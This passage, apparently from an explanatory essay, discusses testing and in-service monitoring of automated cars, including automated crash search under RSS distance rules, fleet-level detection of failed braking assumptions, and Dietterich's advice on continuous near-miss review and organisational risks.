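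An automated search for crashes doesn't need such a list. In the crosswalk experiment described earlier, the search program easily found collisions in which the simulated car had obeyed the RSS distance rules. The researchers wanted to filter these out, but someone looking for loopholes would keep them. It is hard to separate loopholes from crashes that no driver could have prevented. An engineer could replay each crash with a slightly slower approach or earlier braking, and keep only the crashes that the change prevents. This would work well for questions of distance and braking, but less well when the result depends on how a simulated human reacts.

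Once cars are in service, manufacturers can check how often their assumptions fail. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives ten hours a day, and drivers ahead brake harder than the assumed maximum once in every 100,000 hours. The fleet would record such an event about every ten days. If one in 1,000 of these events leads to a crash, the first crash would happen after about 27 years on average. The manufacturer could therefore correct the assumption long before it caused any harm.

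This early warning works only if the car detects the event. A car that misses an obstacle will not record the miss, and Cruise's software recorded a side collision although the woman was in front of the car. Some assumptions also fail too often for an alarm to be useful. Drivers usually follow closer than the RSS distance, so a system that reported every such case would report most of the traffic. It would be more useful to record how hard the driver behind had to brake, even when the automated car had complied with every rule.

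Dietterich recommended this kind of continuous monitoring in his comments on Manheim's post, drawing on Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. Engineers would look for anomalies and near misses, diagnose their causes and update the design. He warned that the biggest threat is often organisational, because budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover weaken the team doing this work. With fewer people reviewing recordings, the number of reported problems may fall while the cars become more dangerous. Regulators who rely on such reports would also need to know how much driving the manufacturer had reviewed.
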